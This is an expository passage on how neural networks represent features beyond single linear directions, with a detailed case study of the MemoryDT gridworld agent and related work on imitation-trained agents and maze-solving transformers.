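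A linear map with enough outputs can read every code described so far in this section. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found an exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a single memory vector, to memorise and repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, represented the token at each position by magnitude instead of direction, which the paper compares to the layers of an onion.

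A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose a key is (1, 0) and a ball is (0, 1), and the network stores the second item in a list at a tenth of the size of the first:

| List | Memory vector |
|---|---|
| Key, key | (1.1, 0) |
| Key, ball | (1, 0.1) |
| Ball, key | (0.1, 1) |
| Ball, ball | (0, 1.1) |

All four vectors lie on one straight line. A threshold on the first coordinate can identify the first item, but the second item alternates between key and ball along the line, so no linear probe can identify it, even with more outputs. To read the second item, we have to work out the first, subtract its vector and look at what remains.

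Networks with 128 or more dimensions stored each position's token in its own linear subspace, although the onion mechanism could still work alongside these subspaces. A shortage of dimensions may therefore encourage networks to use the onion mechanism. These networks show that a trained network can rely on a feature that no linear probe detects, though they are not transformers.

### Beliefs as points in a simplex

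An agent that can't see its whole environment may have to represent how likely each possibility is. A hidden Markov model describes this situation mathematically. It has several hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens, and its belief state is the probability it should assign to each hidden state given the tokens so far.

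With three hidden states, the belief (1, 0, 0) means certainty about the first, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) means complete uncertainty. The probabilities add up to 1, so all possible beliefs lie in a triangle with certainty at the corners. With m hidden states, they lie in a simplex with m − 1 dimensions. Each token moves the point according to Bayes' rule:

new belief = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

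Here η is the old belief as a row of numbers, x is the token, and the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. Suppose state A emits the token F with probability 0.9, while B and C each emit it with probability 0.1. If an observer starts out believing the three states are equally likely and then sees F, the belief becomes about (0.82, 0.09, 0.09), before we account for any move between states.

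A belief can contain more information than the probabilities of the next token. In this example, certainty about B and certainty about C give the same prediction for the next token. But if B always moves to A and C always stays where it is, the two beliefs give different predictions for the token after that, so a model that predicts more than one token ahead has to distinguish them.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (September 2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models track such beliefs. They reported results for six open models and 40 hidden Markov models. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 tokens, written with the letters F, Q and V. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested them on the other 4,000. At the best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, and it was extremely low when they shuffled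 the beliefs or replaced them with random ones.

High scores alone wouldn't show that the models track beliefs, because a linear map turns any belief into next-token probabilities. For one family of hidden Markov models, called Mess3, a linear map also turns those probabilities back into the belief, so a probe on Mess3 can't distinguish a model that tracks beliefs from one that tracks only the next token. The theory predicts that the activations won't predict beliefs better than next-token probabilities do in this case, and Balcells and colleagues found that they didn't. For the Wing and Strata families, next-token probabilities don't determine the belief, and the activations did predict beliefs better than those probabilities did. Across most models and processes, the size of this advantage correlated at 0.85 or higher with the size the theory predicted. This is much better evidence than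 the raw scores, since the theory also predicted where the advantage would be absent.

They also replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions. Doing this in the last third of the layers moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. But the change in next-token information could explain this result, so it is unclear whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

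The pattern also depends on the layer. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Mess3 and found the belief triangle in the final activations, but a different pattern just after the attention layer. Attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each past token, whereas under Bayes' rule the tokens affect the belief jointly. The next layer turns the pattern found after attention into the belief triangle.

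When several processes interact, storing every combination of their states soon takes many dimensions. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, November 2026) reported on transformers trained to predict two artificial processes that respond to each other's outputs. If one process has 3 hidden states and the other has 9, counting its latest output, a joint belief needs 3 × 9 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while two separate beliefs need only 2 + 8 = 10. The transformer stored the beliefs separately, and linear probes recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one process closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited predictions and the correct ones for the new combination of beliefs.

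With three to five linked processes, the activations used about as many dimensions as predicted for separate beliefs. Hiding one process's outputs made the beliefs harder to separate, and the transformers used more dimensions. Ehrlich and colleagues studied only small transformers trained on artificial data, and some of the processes were hard to steer this way.

### Directions built from shared parts

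A model can also have many directions that are related to each other. The linear probes for Othello-GPT use 192 of them, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states ("mine", "yours" and "empty"). Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these can be built from separate parts for squares and states, which they call colours. Their probe calculates

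score(square s, colour c) = rₛᵀ B f_c, where B = M(h).

M is a learned linear map that turns the activation h into a matrix B. The vector rₛ represents the square and f_c represents the colour. For a given square and colour, the score is an ordinary dot product with h, so every combination still has its own direction. But all the "mine" directions share one colour vector, and the three directions for a square share one square vector. These directions combine the square and colour vectors by multiplication, whereas the candidate-digit directions in the Sudoku network looked like sums of row, column and box directions.

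With 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, the probe was 99% accurate, about as accurate as the separate linear probes, and had only 57.5% as many parameters. With 64 numbers for each square, the probe can store all 192 directions separately, so its success would not be evidence of shared parts.

The researchers also compressed the original directions to the same number of parameters with singular value decomposition, which doesn't separate squares from colours, and accuracy fell to 85%. This comparison slightly favours the new probe, because they trained it for accuracy, while the decomposition only approximates the old probe's weights. The square vectors provide additional evidence. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, far more than for a probe trained on random codes for the same boards.

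Changing a square's colour vector also changed the network's predicted moves correctly, even for several squares at once. The ordinary linear directions worked about as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the network computes with separate squares and colours, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that it does.

### Finding out which shape we have

When one direction fits badly, we can first let the probe use more dimensions. We train it to predict all the feature's values but limit its rank, the number of independent directions it can use, to one, then two, then three, and plot its score on new data against the rank. We can also check how the variation between the groups' averages is spread across dimensions. If seven averages lie on a line, one dimension accounts for all the variation. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, two dimensions account for half each, and if they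 form a regular simplex, six dimensions account for a sixth each. Real activations will be messier. If a linear probe does badly at every rank but a nonlinear probe does well, the groups may be arranged concentrically, or the label may combine two features, as "black" and "white" did in Othello.

Next, we plot the residuals from the one-dimensional fit against the feature's true value. Random scatter suggests noise or missing information, while a pattern suggests a shape that one direction can't capture. In the table of days, the residuals rise from −2 on Monday to 0.8 on Wednesday, fall to −0.8 on Friday and rise to 2 on Sunday. The sudden drop from 2 on Sunday back to −2 on Monday suggests that the values should form a loop.

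A ring of averages can also be an artefact. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, trained a small transformer on text with a hidden variable that moved step by step around eight states. The average activations for the states formed a ring in the correct order. But just after a move, an activation can still contain traces of the previous state. Because that state is always a neighbour, these traces alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first move, the ring disappeared from the two main components. A weaker ring remained in another plane, where the true order fitted better than all 2,519 other possible orders. An agent's position also changes step by step, so we should take the same precaution when testing how it is represented.

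Finally, we can compare steering along a curve with steering along a straight line. On our circle of days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from every day, while the midpoint of the arc is between Tuesday and Wednesday. The line and the arc almost coincide for neighbouring days, so the comparison needs days that are far apart.

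In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a curve with moving them along a straight line. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The most likely answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that weren't neighbours along the line. They also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model normally produces. For days, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and the gap was similar for months, letters and ages.

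A smooth result does not prove that the model represents a continuous quantity. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activations at layer 28, close to the output, where a smooth path through the activations produces a smooth change in the logits fairly directly. On the same kind of prompts, Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 and found that the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Steering at an early layer too is therefore worthwhile, as is checking whether real inputs ever produce the intermediate activations.

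### What each shape rules out

These shapes are consistent with the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which allows exceptions. The strong version has a one-dimensional form and a looser form, which lets a feature occupy several dimensions as long as a linear map can recover it. Engels and colleagues reject the one-dimensional form but accept that their circles are linear in the looser sense. Lee and Canby's definition of formation also allows several dimensions, since W can have several rows.

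| Shape | What a linear map can read | What the shape contradicts, if the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex of categories | Each member, with its own direction | One direction for the whole category |
| Circle | Both coordinates, and each value with its own threshold | The one-dimensional strong version |
| Spiral | Size and parity on single directions, the last digit in a plane | The one-dimensional strong version, because of the last digit |
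| Concentric code | Often only the largest layer | Both forms of the strong version |
| Belief simplex | The probability of each hidden state | One direction for the whole belief |
| Shared parts | Every combination of parts | The assumption that the directions are unrelated |

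## A gridworld agent tested from clusters to behaviour

The corridor agent in our examples is a simplified version of MemoryDT, a real agent. Joseph Bloom and Jay Bailey analysed it in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023). They started from a heatmap of its embeddings and found a candidate direction for the instruction. They then used that direction to predict which extra objects would make the model act as if it had seen the opposite instruction.

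### The corridor task

The task comes from MiniGrid, a collection of gridworlds, and its rules are on the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page. The agent starts in a small room beside an object, then walks along a narrow hallway that ends in a split. Each end of the split has an object, and the agent has to go to the one that matches the first. Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps). Going to the wrong object or running out of time earns 0.

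In MemoryDT's version, each object is a key or a ball. Bloom and Bailey call the first object the instruction and the other two the targets. The agent sees a 7 × 7 grid of cells from its own point of view. Coordinates give the column and then the row, counting from 0 at the top left. The agent is always at (3, 6), in the middle of the bottom row, and the cell in front of it is (3, 5). At the start, the instruction is at (2, 6), immediately to the agent's left, and the targets are at (1, 2) and (5, 2).

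The best route is four steps forward, a turn and one more step. If the time limit is 50 steps, those six actions earn 0.892, the return that Bloom and Bailey request when they want a perfect run.

Only two facts vary between episodes. Let A be true if the instruction is a key, and B be true if the left target is the ball. The agent should turn left if exactly one is true (A XOR B), and right otherwise. Reversing either fact reverses the correct turn, so an intervention that changes what the model has stored about the instruction should change its next action.

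Two yes-or-no facts give only four versions of the task, so an agent that follows the best route sees only four sequences. Testing a probe on new episodes of that route therefore can't show whether it generalises. A test of generalisation has to use views from off the route.

### An earlier agent and its input code

MiniGrid describes each cell with three numbers, for the object, its colour and the state of a door. The one-layer agent in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, which had to reach a goal among moving obstacles, received these numbers unchanged as input. An obstacle is object 6 and the goal is object 8, so the object value for an obstacle was three quarters of the value for the goal.

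We can see the effect in the cell directly in front of the agent. Each unit of the object number added 0.27 to the preference for "forward" over "right", and each unit of the colour number subtracted 0.742:

| Cell in front | Object number | Colour number | Push towards "forward" over "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

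The embedding therefore detected walls strongly and the goal weakly, but did almost nothing about obstacles, which the attention layer had to handle. When the researchers replaced one attention head's output with its average, the agent walked into obstacles even at a requested return of 0.9. When they did the same to the other head at a requested return of −1, the agent entered the goal from above, which it normally avoided. Removing the MLP's contribution made it approach the goal from the left. Bloom called this analysis a proof of concept and did not consider it rigorous evidence. An early version of the agent had avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, until he gave the last step of each episode extra weight in training.

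A code like this largely fixes the geometry before training starts. All objects that can stand in a given cell share one object vector and one colour vector, scaled by arbitrary numbers, so keys and balls can't have independent directions.

### Observations as sums of vectors

MemoryDT's input has a separate yes-or-no entry for each object, colour and door state in each cell. There are 20 such entries per cell, and 7 × 7 × 20 = 980 in all. Each entry has its own learned embedding with 256 dimensions, and the embedding of an observation is the sum of those that apply:

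O = Σ I(i, j, c) f(i, j, c).

Here f(i, j, c) is the embedding for property c in column i and row j, and I(i, j, c) is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it isn't. For example, the first observation might include f(2, 6, key), f(1, 2, key) and f(5, 2, ball), along with vectors for the colours and walls.

Some of this model's linearity is therefore built in. "There is a key at (2, 6)" has its own direction before any training, and adding an object to the scene always adds a vector. Finding either of these in MemoryDT would not be evidence about what it learned. But no single input entry represents "the instruction is a key". The agent can see its instruction from several places, and each view uses a different entry with its own randomly initialised vector. If those vectors share a direction after training, the model learned that direction.

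The first observation shows the instruction and both targets, but a linear function of the sum can't compute the correct turn, because the turn depends on A XOR B. The later layers therefore have to combine the two facts.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom's first post about the model, describes its training. He used proximal policy optimisation to train a recurrent agent until it reliably solved the task, then recorded 24,000 episodes. In a third of them, the agent chose actions with its normal probabilities. In the rest, he raised the sampling temperature to 5, which made its choices far more random. This made the agent wander and see its instruction from unusual positions. Without these random episodes, most of the relevant embeddings would hardly have been trained.

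MemoryDT learned to predict the recorded actions. It has three layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream and over a million parameters, and it can look back nine time steps. On the best route, the instruction appears only in the first observation, so attention has to carry it forward to when the agent turns. When the requested return is 0, MemoryDT usually walks to the wrong object.

### Reading the clusters against the map

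Bloom and Bailey first looked at the lengths of the embeddings. Those for keys, balls and some others, such as "green", had grown most. The embeddings for a ball at (2, 6), where the instruction first appears, and a ball at (0, 6) were among the longest. The second is harder to explain because a ball can get there only if the agent moves it.

Plotting all the embeddings with principal component analysis revealed little. A heatmap of the cosines between the 98 key and ball embeddings was more useful. With the rows in their original order, it had lines of negative values for pairs of a key and a ball in the same cell, which are the model's antipodal pairs. Values were high for items that occur together, such as a key at (1, 2) and a ball at (5, 2), which form one of the two target arrangements as seen from the start.

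Bloom and Bailey reordered the rows by agglomerative clustering with single linkage on Euclidean distance, so the vectors' lengths affected the result. Two untrained vectors of length 0.32 at right angles are about 0.45 apart, while two trained vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 are 0.63 apart. The untrained pair therefore joins first, despite having nothing in common. This probably did little harm, because a trained vector of length 1 is about 1.05 from a typical untrained one and would join its own group before joining the untrained vectors. Bloom and Bailey warn that the method would probably be too crude for a language model, where at most the largest underlying feature would determine which vectors are closest.

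One cluster contained keys at (0, 5), (2, 6) and (4, 2). These cells have no obvious connection on the grid, and the cluster makes sense only once we work out where the agent must be standing to see a key there:

| Cells in view | Where the agent is | What the object is |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | At the start | Instruction |
| (1, 5), (0, 5) | Two or three steps along, facing left | Instruction |
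| (4, 3), (4, 2) | Three or four steps along, facing back | Instruction |
| (1, 2), (5, 2) | At the start | Targets |
| (1, 6), (5, 6) | At the split, facing forward or back | Targets |

For example, after four steps forward and a half turn, the instruction is four cells ahead and one to the right, at (4, 2). The groups fit the definition of a semantic group quite well, because the vectors in each one come from different views that call for the same decision. But the labels came after the clusters, and Bloom and Bailey chose the groups partly for their high similarity, so we can't also use that similarity as evidence for the groups.

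### Components of the two groups

For the instruction group, Bloom and Bailey ran principal component analysis on the keys and balls at (4, 2), (4, 3), (0, 5) and (2, 6). The first two components explained 85.12% of the variance. The first component separated keys from balls at every position, so they took it as their candidate for the instruction direction.

The baseline has to allow for the antipodal pairs. If each cell's key and ball are opposites and the four cells are otherwise unrelated, the eight vectors lie along four perpendicular axes, and the first two components explain half the variance. Choosing a group because its vectors look similar would raise this somewhat, but even if every pair of axes had a cosine of 0.23, about the highest we would expect among 100 random vectors in 256 dimensions, the first two components would explain only 62%. So 85% is well above chance, unless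 training has confined all the embeddings to a space with far fewer dimensions.

The clean split between keys and balls is weaker evidence than it looks. The key and ball at each position form an antipodal pair, so they fall on opposite sides along any axis. The split therefore requires only that the keys at all four positions fall on the same side, which would happen one time in eight if the four pairs were unrelated.

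Cells outside the group provide a better check because the first component wasn't fitted to their embeddings. Bloom and Bailey took the component's dot product with every key and ball embedding and arranged the results on the grid, which they call a feature map. The direction was present to varying degrees at many other positions where the agent might see its instruction, with similar sizes and opposite signs for keys and balls. This is evidence that these positions share the direction, although they judged the pattern by eye. The second component had no clear meaning. It roughly distinguished between the view from the start and the view looking back, but with opposite signs for keys and balls, and it also appeared at (3, 4), which doesn't fit that reading.

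The targets had a different structure. Their first two components explained 83.69% of the variance and had fairly clear roles. The first reflected the arrangement of the targets as seen from the start, and the second as seen from the end of the corridor. These two views share a meaning, yet MemoryDT gave them nearly perpendicular directions. Bloom and Bailey found only a faint hint of a common target direction, which they suspect would have grown with longer training. The hypothesis that every semantic group has its own direction would therefore have passed for the instruction and mostly failed for the targets.

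The post contradicts itself on several details:

| Detail | One version | Another version | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction group | Five positions, so ten vectors | Four positions, so eight vectors; later "6 vectors" | Eight, for the 85.12% figure |
| Target group | Two clusters of two antipodal pairs, so eight vectors | "Four embeddings" | Eight |
| Targets seen from the end of the corridor | (1, 6) and (5, 6) | (1, 2) and (5, 2) | (1, 6) and (5, 6), by the geometry |
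| One of the cells used in the behavioural test | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | (4, 2), which is in the group |

The only slip that affects a result is the mention of six vectors. It appears alongside the claim that the first component alone explains 60% of the variance, and we can't tell whether this figure comes from the same analysis as the 85.12%.

### Adding decoys to the first observation

If several embeddings represent the instruction along one shared direction, adding other embeddings that contain the opposite value should cancel it. Bloom and Bailey predicted that when the instruction was a key at (2, 6), adding the embeddings for a ball at (0, 5) and a ball at (4, 2) to the first observation would make the model behave as if the instruction were a ball. No observation in the training data looked like this modified one.

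A made-up example shows why they expected to need two decoys. Suppose the key contributes 3 along the instruction direction, a ball in its place would contribute −3, and each decoy ball contributes −2.5. One decoy lowers the total to 0.5, which still corresponds to "key", and a second lowers it to −2, which corresponds to "ball". If the output depends linearly on this total, one decoy has 42% of the effect of changing the instruction itself, and two have 83%.

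They tested all eight combinations of instruction, target arrangement and requested return (0.892 or 0). In each, the agent had walked forward four times and was about to turn. They measured the share of the logit difference between "left" and "right" that the decoys restored, where 1 matches the effect of changing the instruction itself. With both decoys, most shares were around 0.80 to 0.90, and the best was 0.92.

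In about half the cases, one decoy had roughly half the effect of two, while in others it had almost none. With a ball as the instruction, a ball on the left, a key on the right and a requested return of 0, a decoy key at (0, 5) alone had 0.43 of the effect of both decoys together, while one at (4, 2) alone had 0.03. An S-shaped response would explain some of this variation, because a decoy that doesn't bring the total close to zero would barely affect the output. But it would explain a difference between two decoys only if they contain different amounts of the direction, or if the model also responds to something else in them.

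The pair might also have succeeded because the model compares the number of keys with the number of balls. The first observation always contains one key and one ball as targets, so the instruction object gives it either one more key than balls or one fewer. The model could identify its instruction from that difference, and adding two balls would reverse the comparison. The target embeddings count against this explanation, because a key at (1, 2) is similar to a ball at (5, 2), which we wouldn't expect if every key vector mainly recorded "one more key". But Bloom and Bailey don't report the obvious control, which is to add two balls in cells where the feature map is close to zero. It would also have helped to put decoys in a cell that they left out of the component analysis, such as (1, 5).

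### Changing the component directly

The decoys contain more than the instruction direction, so Bloom and Bailey ran two more checks. First, they plotted each observation's dot product with the first component against the logit difference. The pair of decoys moved the observation less far along the component than a real change of instruction did, which may be why the shares stayed below 1. Second, they changed only the component in the first observation, without adding any objects. The resulting curves looked much like those from the decoys but were clearer.

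They conclude that the instruction direction entirely explains the effect of the decoys. The similar curves support this but don't establish it, since the decoys could work through some other part of their vectors. A direct test would add both decoys while holding the component along the instruction direction at its original value. If the effect disappeared, that would show it came through that component.

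The paper reports no comparison with random directions, but the design partly makes up for that. In most of the combinations, reversing the component turned a preference for "left" into one for "right" or vice versa, depending on where the targets were and which return was requested. A direction that merely favoured one turn would push the same way every time. A random direction would also be unlikely to reverse the preference correctly in both arrangements.

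The logit difference followed an S-shaped curve when the instruction was a ball, a ball was on the left and the requested return was high. It was closer to a straight line when the instruction was a key, a key was on the left and the requested return was 0. Bloom and Bailey suggest that the model may use different mechanisms in different situations. A readout with a single weight for "key" would not capture such differences even if the direction is right.

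### The arrangement that didn't flip

Reversing the component did not reverse the preference when the key was on the left, the ball was on the right and the requested return was 0.892. Bloom and Bailey take this to mean that MemoryDT doesn't quite implement A XOR B, and they leave the explanation to future work.

Bloom's first post describes odd behaviour in what seems to be the same situation. When the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the requested return is about 0.9, MemoryDT's choice of action at the split is uncertain. If it always takes its most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view at (4, 2). It then turns right again to face the key and collects the reward. The detour takes two extra steps, which would lower the reward only from 0.892 to 0.856 under a 50-step limit.

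The logit difference for that situation was −0.066, so the model preferred neither turn. Changing the instruction to a ball moved it to −8.275, a strong preference for "right", where the ball is. The post gives the requested return as 0, which must be a slip, because it also reports that the model turns right 88% of the time at a return of 0. If the two posts describe the same case, the instruction still had a large effect, but it only brought the preference close to zero and did not reverse it.

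The difference between the "left" and "right" logits is then a poor measure of which object the agent is heading for, since three right turns leave it facing the same way as one left turn. We could run each edited episode to the end and record which target the agent reaches, but Bloom and Bailey report only the logits at the split.

### The same decoys in a second model

Bloom and Bailey also tried the decoys on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same data with a different kind of MLP layer. At a requested return of 0.892, adding two decoys came closer than in MemoryDT to matching the effect of changing the instruction, and sometimes exceeded that effect. The effects of single decoys were again uneven.

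The decoys transferred to the second model, but this experiment doesn't show whether the direction did. The two models started from different random vectors, so the first model's first component would mean nothing in the second, and Bloom and Bailey don't report clusters or components for the second model. Both models confuse the same objects, which suggests that the training data make this confusion likely. The decoys would also fool a model that compared the numbers of keys and balls.

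The decoys are adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Some researchers argue that networks that are easier to interpret are also harder to fool. MemoryDT is a small counterexample. It treats a key in any of several cells as the same instruction, which makes it easy to interpret but also easy to fool. This works on every observation it normally receives. To resist the decoys, it would need extra computation to check whether an observation was possible, which would make it harder to understand.

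### A direction in the input, without a probe

Bloom and Bailey did not train a probe with labels. An ordinary probe on the embeddings alone would have been uninformative, because a linear boundary can separate 98 vectors in 256 dimensions however we label them. A probe fitted at some positions and tested at others would have measured the pattern that is visible in the feature map.

The larger gap is in the later activations. Our claim about the corridor agent concerned the residual stream after the middle layer, at the moment of the turn. Bloom's first post reports tracing the instruction directly from the first observation to the latest one by swapping activations between runs. Nobody has reported whether a linear probe can read it at the latest observation, or whether the instruction keeps the same direction on the way. MemoryDT gives fairly good evidence that the model uses a shared direction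 in the embedding of its first observation, but almost none about how it represents the instruction afterwards.

It is also unclear how the embeddings came to share a direction. Bloom and Bailey suggest that it may have formed in the embeddings that occur most often and then spread to the others, or that it may be a weighted average of the embeddings' random initial directions. Saving the embeddings at regular points during training would help to decide between these explanations.

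### Later work

No other group appears to have replicated the study, although the *Decision Transformer Interpretability* project has published its training scripts and an app for playing MiniGrid games while watching a model's predictions and activations. The nearest later work on this kind of model is *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (2025). It examines how the embeddings of Elastic Decision Transformers, a more flexible variant, change when training includes intrinsic motivation, a learning signal that doesn't come from the task's reward. It doesn't address whether separate embeddings share a task direction.

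In a progress report on Manifund, a site for funding research, Bloom wrote that several attempts to trace circuits in gridworld models had failed before the MemoryDT result, partly because the computation was spread over many components. He then moved on to language models, applying similar ideas to GPT-J with Matthew Watkins, and later switched to sparse autoencoders.

*Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, written with Watkins, did use trained probes, one for each letter of the alphabet, to detect tokens that begin with that letter. It predicted a token's first letter by choosing the probe direction with the highest cosine similarity to the token's embedding. This was right for about 98.7% of 46,893 tokens. GPT-J itself got about 96.7% right when asked for the first letter.

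Projecting the correct letter's direction out of a token's embedding had surprisingly little effect. GPT-J still named the right letter about 94.5% of the time, probably because the correct letter's probe typically has a positive cosine with the embedding and the other 25 have slightly negative ones, so a value of zero is often still the highest. After the projection, the correct probe still had the highest cosine for 74.4% of all tokens.

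Reflecting the embedding, which makes the correct letter's cosine negative, worked better, but GPT-J still answered wrongly only 25.2% of the time. In 91% of those errors, it named another letter from the same token, usually the second. MemoryDT's instruction is easier to reverse because it has only two values, on opposite sides of one direction, so moving away from "key" moves toward "ball". A letter has 25 alternatives and no opposite, so pushing an embedding away from P doesn't determine which letter should replace it.

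## Agents trained to imitate recorded behaviour

MemoryDT is one small network trained on one task, so it leaves open whether other models trained on recordings also use linear directions to represent what matters for their actions. Other decision transformers would be the closest comparison, but *Toward Explainable Offline RL*, which studies Elastic Decision Transformers, doesn't test semantic groups.

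Better evidence comes from models that imitate recorded behaviour without taking a requested return as input. These include networks that predict the moves of agents with hidden goals, transformers that solve mazes, and robot controllers.

### Inferring a goal that the data never name

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer with 256 dimensions on recordings of expert agents in a 7 × 7 grid. The grid has eight coloured squares and four walls in random places, and each of the 16 training tasks is a list of six colours to step on in order. The colours always come in the same pairs (0 then 1, 2 then 3, 4 then 5, 6 then 7), and each pair is one subgoal. The transformer is given the grid and the agent's moves, but no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels,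 so it has to infer where the agent is heading to predict the next move well.

The researchers then trained linear probes to identify the current subgoal from a single activation. Averaged over ten trained networks, accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% in the middle. The four subgoals are equally common in the list of tasks, so guessing would give 25%. Close to the output, the probes did worse on networks trained for more than 100,000 steps.

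Some errors are unavoidable, because nothing reveals the first subgoal before the agent starts moving. But the subgoals are also easier to predict than the 25% figure suggests. An agent that has just stepped on colour 0 always goes to colour 1 next, and in the 16 tasks each completed pair leads to only two possible next pairs. Suppose we guess the subgoal from nothing but the last coloured square the agent stepped on. If the six stretches of a task take equally long, we would be right

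(1/4 + 1 + 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 ≈ 71%

of the time. The probes therefore beat chance but fall well short of this simple rule, so a linear probe recovers only part of what the history reveals about the subgoal. The probing experiments also have no untrained network or shuffled labels for comparison. The stronger evidence comes from interventions.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to change

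Kobayashi and colleagues trained one controller per subgoal. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activation e with

e + Ue,

where U is a matrix of rank 16. The controller thus adds a vector that depends on the current activation and lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. The transformer's weights stayed fixed while the researchers trained U to make its predictions match the moves of an agent pursuing that subgoal.

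The researchers tested the controllers on a task with twelve colours, twice as many as in training, and switched from one controller to the next by hand. None of this task's steps from one pair to the next appeared in the training tasks. The model often completed the whole sequence when the controllers acted near the middle layer, but less often when they acted closer to the input or output. The same pattern appeared in a second environment, where a simulated four-legged robot walks to coloured squares, with a state-space model (another kind of sequence network) in place of the transformer.

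Probes could still decode the subgoal from late layers, where the controllers worked poorly. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a single move, which would explain why a change near the output comes too late. Othello-GPT's last two layers behaved similarly. If we steer only at the layer with the most accurate probe, we may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

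The controllers' success doesn't establish that each subgoal has its own direction, because they learn from the model's output, as distributed alignment search does, and can change 16 dimensions at once. But they probably do more than override the model. If they only overrode it, we would expect them to work at least as well near the output. They also worked on orders of subgoals that were absent from both their training and the model's.

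### Reinforcement learning inside the residual stream

These controllers needed subgoal labels. To find controllers without labels, the researchers trained a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the activations from a whole recording and proposes a code of eight numbers at each step. A decoder turns the code into a matrix U. A switch β, between 0 and 1, decides how far to replace the previous code with the new proposal z̃:

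z(t) = β(t) z̃(t) + (1 − β(t)) z(t − 1).

The training objective did not reward infrequent switching, but β jumped to about 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoal and stayed near 0 otherwise. This happened only when the base model was frozen. When both networks were trained together, β usually jumped just once, at the start.

The codes had a moderate effect on behaviour. In the robot environment, the researchers collected codes that were active when the robot reached a certain colour, then inserted them at step 30 in new layouts. The robot reached that colour in 36% of runs, up from 23%. For a pair of colours that never follow each other in the training data, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

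Finally, a new policy learned by trial and error which code to use, while the base model and the decoder stayed fixed. The agent received a reward only if it completed the entire sequence. Sampling individual moves from the base model completes the sequence about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning on those moves did not succeed within a million episodes. Learning to choose codes produced a high success rate, but it failed if the code changed at every step or if the metacontroller had trained together with the base model.

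This is good evidence that the imitation model contains something like reusable subgoals, because its weights did not change during the reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence for linear features, because a code is useful here if it leads to reward, whether or not it corresponds to a linear direction.

### Mazes written as text

In a maze, we know exactly what the model should represent. For *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on solved mazes written as text. Each text lists the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then gives the start, the target and the shortest path. The better of the two models they studied, with 9.6 million parameters, produced exactly the right path in 82.4% of new 6 × 6 mazes without loops, though some of its other paths went through walls.

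The researchers took the activation at the token that marks the start of the path and trained a linear probe for each side of each square to predict whether there was a wall. Together, the probes could reconstruct the maze, most accurately at layer 2. An average of the input embeddings could show how many connections each square has, but not generally where they lead, so the model must have combined the two ends of each connection by that layer. During training, the maze became easier to decode from the activation at about the same time as the models became better at solving new mazes. This is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the activation would change the path.

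Nearby squares also developed more similar embeddings than distant squares, although nothing in the input code marks two squares as neighbours. This may just reflect co-occurrence, since each entry in the list puts two neighbouring squares side by side.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) did intervene on their models. They studied two six-layer models with 512 dimensions. One learned a separate vector for each position in the text and solved 96.6% of mazes. The other used rotary encoding, which represents position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers, and solved 94.3%. In both models, parts of the first attention layer gather information about the two squares of a connection at the semicolon that follows it.

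The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after the first layer, then used decision trees to find which of its features indicated each connection. The two models were trained on the same task but represented connections differently. The rotary model used one feature, and therefore one direction, for each connection. The other model used two features for each connection, one specific to that connection and a general one that appeared for all connections.

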